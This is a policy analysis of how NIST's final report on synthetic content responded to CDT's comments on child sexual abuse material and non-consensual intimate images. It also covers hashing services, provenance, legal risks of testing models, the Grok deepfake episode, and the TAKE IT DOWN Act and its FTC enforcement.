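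CDT also wanted companies to work with researchers to design projects. This could make studies more practical, since company staff know what data exists. It could also weaken the independence that CDT valued, because a company that helps choose the research question can steer it away from an embarrassing answer. CDT did not suggest a safeguard against this.

NIST could easily have met this request with one sentence. CDT's proposed wording covered "generative AI developers and deployers, social media platforms, and other industry actors" and did not single out particular firms. None of the five lists of topics for further work in the final report's main text identifies who should provide the data. The closest passage is in the chapter on testing, where NIST says that sharing datasets, experimental setups and code helps others reproduce results. In the draft, NIST recommended providing these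 to "the public", but the final version does not specify who should receive them.

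## Why CDT wanted child abuse material and non-consensual images treated separately

CDT's third request concerned the chapter where NIST discussed child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII) together. CDT agreed that the two cause similar harm, but argued that the draft sometimes assumed measures suited to CSAM would also suit NCII.

Consent matters for one kind of material but not the other. Making or possessing CSAM is generally a crime, and nobody's permission makes it lawful, while an intimate picture of an adult can be harmless or abusive depending on what that adult agreed to. If a woman lets her partner take an intimate photo of her and he later posts it online without asking, the copies on his phone and on the website are identical, but only the posted one is NCII. NIST made a similar point in the draft, that a person may agree to have an AI image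 of themselves created but not distributed.

CSAM is not always easy to identify either. In the final report, NIST said it was not fully clear how to classify some wholly synthetic images of a young person whose age is uncertain. Reviewers can at least examine the image for signs of age, but they usually can't tell from it whether someone consented.

NIST kept the two categories together in the final report but added, near the start of the chapter, that measures "may not work equally across all forms of CSAM and NCII". This resembles CDT's point, but NIST's example is that software that classifies images works better when nudity is obvious, which NIST had already said in the draft about one type of filter. NIST also added that adult nudity is often consensual, or doesn't show a real person, and so may not be NCII. This is closer to CDT's argument, because CDT had named both kinds of image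 among the lawful material that broad filters could remove, but the wording is too ordinary to prove that NIST took the point from CDT.

### Removing images from training data

Developers train image generators on large collections of pictures, often from the open web. One widely used collection, LAION-5B, contained real CSAM even though its developers had tried to filter out harmful material. In the draft, NIST suggested training a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, on known CSAM, known NCII and other explicit pictures. Developers could then use the classifier to find and remove similar images before training a generator.

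CDT supported removing known non-consensual intimate images (NCII), meaning images that a developer knows the person depicted did not agree to. It objected to going further because classifiers cannot determine consent from an image, so they would either be unreliable or treat every explicit image as suspect. CDT feared that this would also remove lawful material, including medical content. NIST's draft had given a more everyday example of removing too much, in which excluding all pictures of people in revealing clothes at the beach might make a model bad at beach scenes.

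Despite CDT's objection, NIST's final report kept the suggestion about classifiers almost unchanged, though it dropped the beach example. It added that developers may need to go beyond current "not safe for work" filters, which miss some explicit images. The final report is also firmer about consent. The draft said that consent "may not be evident" from the content, and the final report says that it is "not typically evident", a point that CDT thought undermined the suggestion about classifiers.

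There is a serious case for filtering more training data than CDT would accept. According to NIST, a model can combine concepts it learned from separate, lawful images. Removing all CSAM from the training data may therefore not stop a model from producing it, and the model may also be able to make sexual images of an adult who appears in the data only fully clothed. NIST raised this problem for innocent pictures of children in its draft and extended it to adults in the final report. CDT's narrower rule would keep existing victims' pictures out of the next model, but it would do little to protect people whose pictures nobody has abused yet.

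Separating the categories does not resolve this conflict, because the same training data matters for both. If a developer removes adult sexual material as a precaution against child sexual abuse material, it also removes the lawful images that CDT wanted to protect, whatever its policy on non-consensual images. Broad filtering is also an incomplete solution, because it can lower the quality of unrelated images, and NIST reported that malicious users often turn to freely available models whose safeguards they can remove.

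### Filters, warnings and a question about consent

Once a model is in use, an input filter can check each request, for instance against a list of blocked words, and an output filter can withhold the generated image. CDT called these common-sense measures, but it doubted that output filters were a desirable way to prevent NCII, since they would also block lawful images whose subjects had consented.

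CDT suggested two measures that were missing from the draft. A service could show a message when a request triggers a filter, to make the user pause. It could also ask whether the person in the proposed sexual image had agreed to it. CDT assumed that checking the answer would be too burdensome and admitted that people could easily get around the question, but it thought asking might still reduce NCII and called for research to find out.

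The final report adopted only part of the first idea. NIST described warning messages as a growing area of research, noted that mainly search engines had used them so far, and said that developers could consider them for generative AI. But it discussed them only for people looking for CSAM, and it did not mention asking about consent. It added that keyword lists would probably help less against NCII because consent is hard to determine. This is one of the few places where NIST distinguished the two categories as CDT had asked.

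A service can warn every user who asks for CSAM that the material is illegal. Someone who asks for a sexual picture of an adult may be acting lawfully, so asking that user about consent makes more sense than a warning. This difference supports CDT's request to discuss the two kinds of material separately.

A public case soon tested such safeguards. In early 2026, users flooded the social media site X with sexualised deepfakes of real people, made with Grok, an AI service available on the site, according to CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*. Elon Musk, X's owner, at first brushed off the critics, but criminal and civil investigations and lawsuits followed. In *csam*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn date the start of the trend to late 2025 and say that the people Grok undressed or put in bikinis included children.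 Police have since arrested people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases after X reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States.

Musk joined in by having Grok put his own face on a picture of a man in a bikini, and called the result "perfect". A filter that examined only the pictures could not have distinguished his, which he welcomed, from those of people who had never agreed. Removing known NCII from the training data would not have helped much either, because users were asking Grok to alter ordinary pictures.

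A narrower rule against undressing real people in photographs would probably have done more. It would inconvenience some consenting adults but would not affect medical illustrations or fictional art. NIST came close to this in the final report by adding terms for undressing people to its examples of what a keyword filter might block. Pictures of people in bikinis would still be difficult for filters that look for nudity.

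Lawmakers can also draw such a rule too broadly. Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology, and xAI, Musk's AI company, sued in July 2026 to block it. In *nudify*, Masnick condemned the apps but argued that the law was overbroad and almost certainly unconstitutional.

### Matching known images

Once someone has identified an abusive image, platforms can search for copies with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. They can share hashes without sharing the pictures. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays roughly the same when someone compresses or recolours the picture, so it can find altered copies but also produces some false matches. NIST warned that AI models can reconstruct images from some perceptual hashes, so a leaked database could expose victims again.

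The two categories differ in who can confirm that an image belongs in the database. NCMEC adds CSAM that people have reported to it. For NCII, the person in the picture usually has to confirm that they did not consent. CDT asked NIST to discuss two services that share hashes, Take It Down and StopNCII. NCMEC runs Take It Down for people whose intimate images show them before they turned 18, and offers it in more than 30 languages, according to the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*. StopNCII covers adults.

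The draft's chapter does not mention StopNCII.org or Take It Down. In the final version, NIST mentions StopNCII.org once, as an example of victims tagging their own images, but does not name Take It Down or assess how well either service works. CDT had wanted NIST to describe the services' difficulties and suggest improvements, including more transparency and consultation with the people affected.

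Transparency matters because one wrong entry in the database can affect many platforms. If a politician reports an embarrassing but lawful photograph as NCII and the database accepts it, every participating platform might remove the picture, and the person who posted it might not learn why. Publishing the number of matches and successful appeals would help outsiders judge how often this happens.

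In the final report, NIST also called for research into ways to relieve victims of the burden of proof and to notify them of abuse. This would help people who now have to search for their own images, but requiring less proof to add images to a database will make it easier to misuse. In the same chapter, NIST wrote that hashing "will prevent all harms" from these images. The draft had said that it "may not prevent the harms", and the rest of the new sentence makes sense only if "not" is added.

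The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later drew the distinction that CDT had sought. In 2026 guidance, the FTC suggested that platforms use hashing to keep removed images from reappearing, and that they share hashes with Take It Down for images of minors and with StopNCII.org for images of adults.

### What provenance can and cannot do for victims

CDT accepted that watermarks and metadata might help identify synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII). It pointed out that these tools would not undo the harm of distributing those images, or help people whose authentic images were circulating. For example, a woman may be glad that a fake nude picture of her is labeled as fake, but still be harmed because her colleagues have seen it.

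The draft already said that victims suffer humiliation whether or not an image has a label. It also suggested that people might avoid abusing tools that mark their output, but acknowledged too little research to support this. The final report repeats the first point and adds that images known to be fake can still do harm if they show real people.

NIST also added that provenance data may help distinguish synthetic images from authentic ones. This matters particularly for CSAM because authentic images presumably show real victims, and investigators could then look first for children who may be in danger. But offenders could put false AI markings on real images, so investigators cannot safely treat such a marking as proof that no child was harmed.

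### The legal risk of testing for CSAM

A company that tests whether its model can produce CSAM may commit a crime if the model does produce it. Building a classifier to detect CSAM carries a similar risk, because the developer may need to possess illegal images to train it. CDT suggested that lawmakers might need to create safe harbours for people who detect and filter CSAM to prevent abuse.

The draft mentioned the ban on possessing CSAM, but its section on testing recommended trying harmful requests and did not discuss the legal danger. In the final report, NIST stated that companies had no legal immunity for testing models for AI-generated CSAM. It proposed research into the effect of the law but did not recommend a safe harbour. It suggested that developers might instead estimate the risk from a model's lawful abilities, but said researchers did not yet know how far this would work.

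The United Kingdom has since chosen a legal exemption for testing models. The government told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" for doing so, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records. The technology news site DIGIT reported that because existing law kept developers from testing models, others could remove images only after somebody had created them. It also cited figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-safety charity, which removed 426 items of abuse imagery between January and October 2025, about twice as many as a year earlier.

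The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the government's page *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Ministers can now permit selected organisations to possess image generators made to produce child abuse images, for purposes such as testing the generators' capabilities, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Independent researchers without permission would presumably still face legal risk.

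*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes a single British defence for testing models for CSAM, NCII and extreme pornography, which does not follow CDT's general advice to separate the categories. A single defence seems reasonable, since testers may need the same protection for all three. CDT's argument is stronger for measures used to decide which images to block.

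### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a federal law separate from NCMEC's hash service of the same name, on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of identifiable people, including realistic AI forgeries, and applies different tests to adults and minors.

| | Images of adults | Images of minors |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic images | The publisher knew, or should have known, that the person could reasonably expect privacy when someone made or obtained the image | No test of privacy or consent |
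| AI forgeries | The person did not consent to publication | No test of consent |
| Further conditions | The person did not voluntarily expose what the image shows in a public or commercial setting; it is not a matter of public concern; publication causes harm or the publisher intends it to | The publisher intends to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire |
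| Maximum prison sentence | Two years | Three years |

The new offences exclude images that count as child pornography under federal law, which other statutes already cover. Congress also specified that consent to an image's creation does not establish consent to its publication. Lawmakers therefore made much the same distinction in the criminal part of the Act that CDT wanted from NIST.

The Act uses the same removal procedure for everyone. The person depicted, or a representative, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. This addresses the consent problem by relying on the person depicted, who should know whether they consented, but the platform has little time to check whether the request is honest.

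CDT had opposed this part of the bill. In *Concerns Regarding the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a letter to senators, CDT and eleven other groups called the distribution of such images profoundly harmful, but objected that the removal system lacked the criminal part's exceptions for consensual commercial pornography and matters of public concern. They expected the deadline to push platforms toward automated filters, and said people already abused the takedown procedure in US copyright law, even though it had more safeguards.

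The letter's other main concern was privacy. The groups argued that a provider of end-to-end encrypted messages cannot remove pictures it cannot see, and might weaken its encryption to comply. They asked Congress to limit the removal duty to public forums. The FTC still lists messaging among the services the Act covers.

Supporters disputed the constitutional objection. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the bill was narrowly tailored to an urgent problem and consistent with decades of free-speech law. On its Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy, NCMEC welcomed the removal duty as important to empowering victims. Delay can harm victims because other people can copy an image while a platform investigates.

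The FTC began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. It opened a complaints website after reminding fifteen large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their obligations (FTC, 2026). It also warned twelve "nudify" sites and threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its letter, the FTC objects to the lack of a process for requesting removal, but says the letter is not a formal finding that the site broke the law. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to report platforms that had not acted within 48 hours.

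CDT's Becca Branum told CyberScoop that some of the FTC's requirements, such as simple ways to report images, matched best practice, but she expected the fines to make platforms remove almost anything reported. The text of the Act supports this concern because it protects platforms from liability for removing lawful material in good faith. Branum spoke before enforcement began, so she based her prediction on incentives and experience with copyright law rather than on platforms' decisions under the Act.

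CDT has also tried to influence how companies apply the law. In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, Branum (2025) urged companies to let victims report images without opening an account and to avoid making victims look at the images again. She also wanted companies to protect consensual content and disclose more about how they handle complaints. On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, she worried that lawmakers might copy the removal model for other content that is even harder to identify than NCII. The person shown in an intimate image can usually say whether she agreed to its publication, but a public official's complaint about an alleged falsehood does much less to establish that the statement is false.
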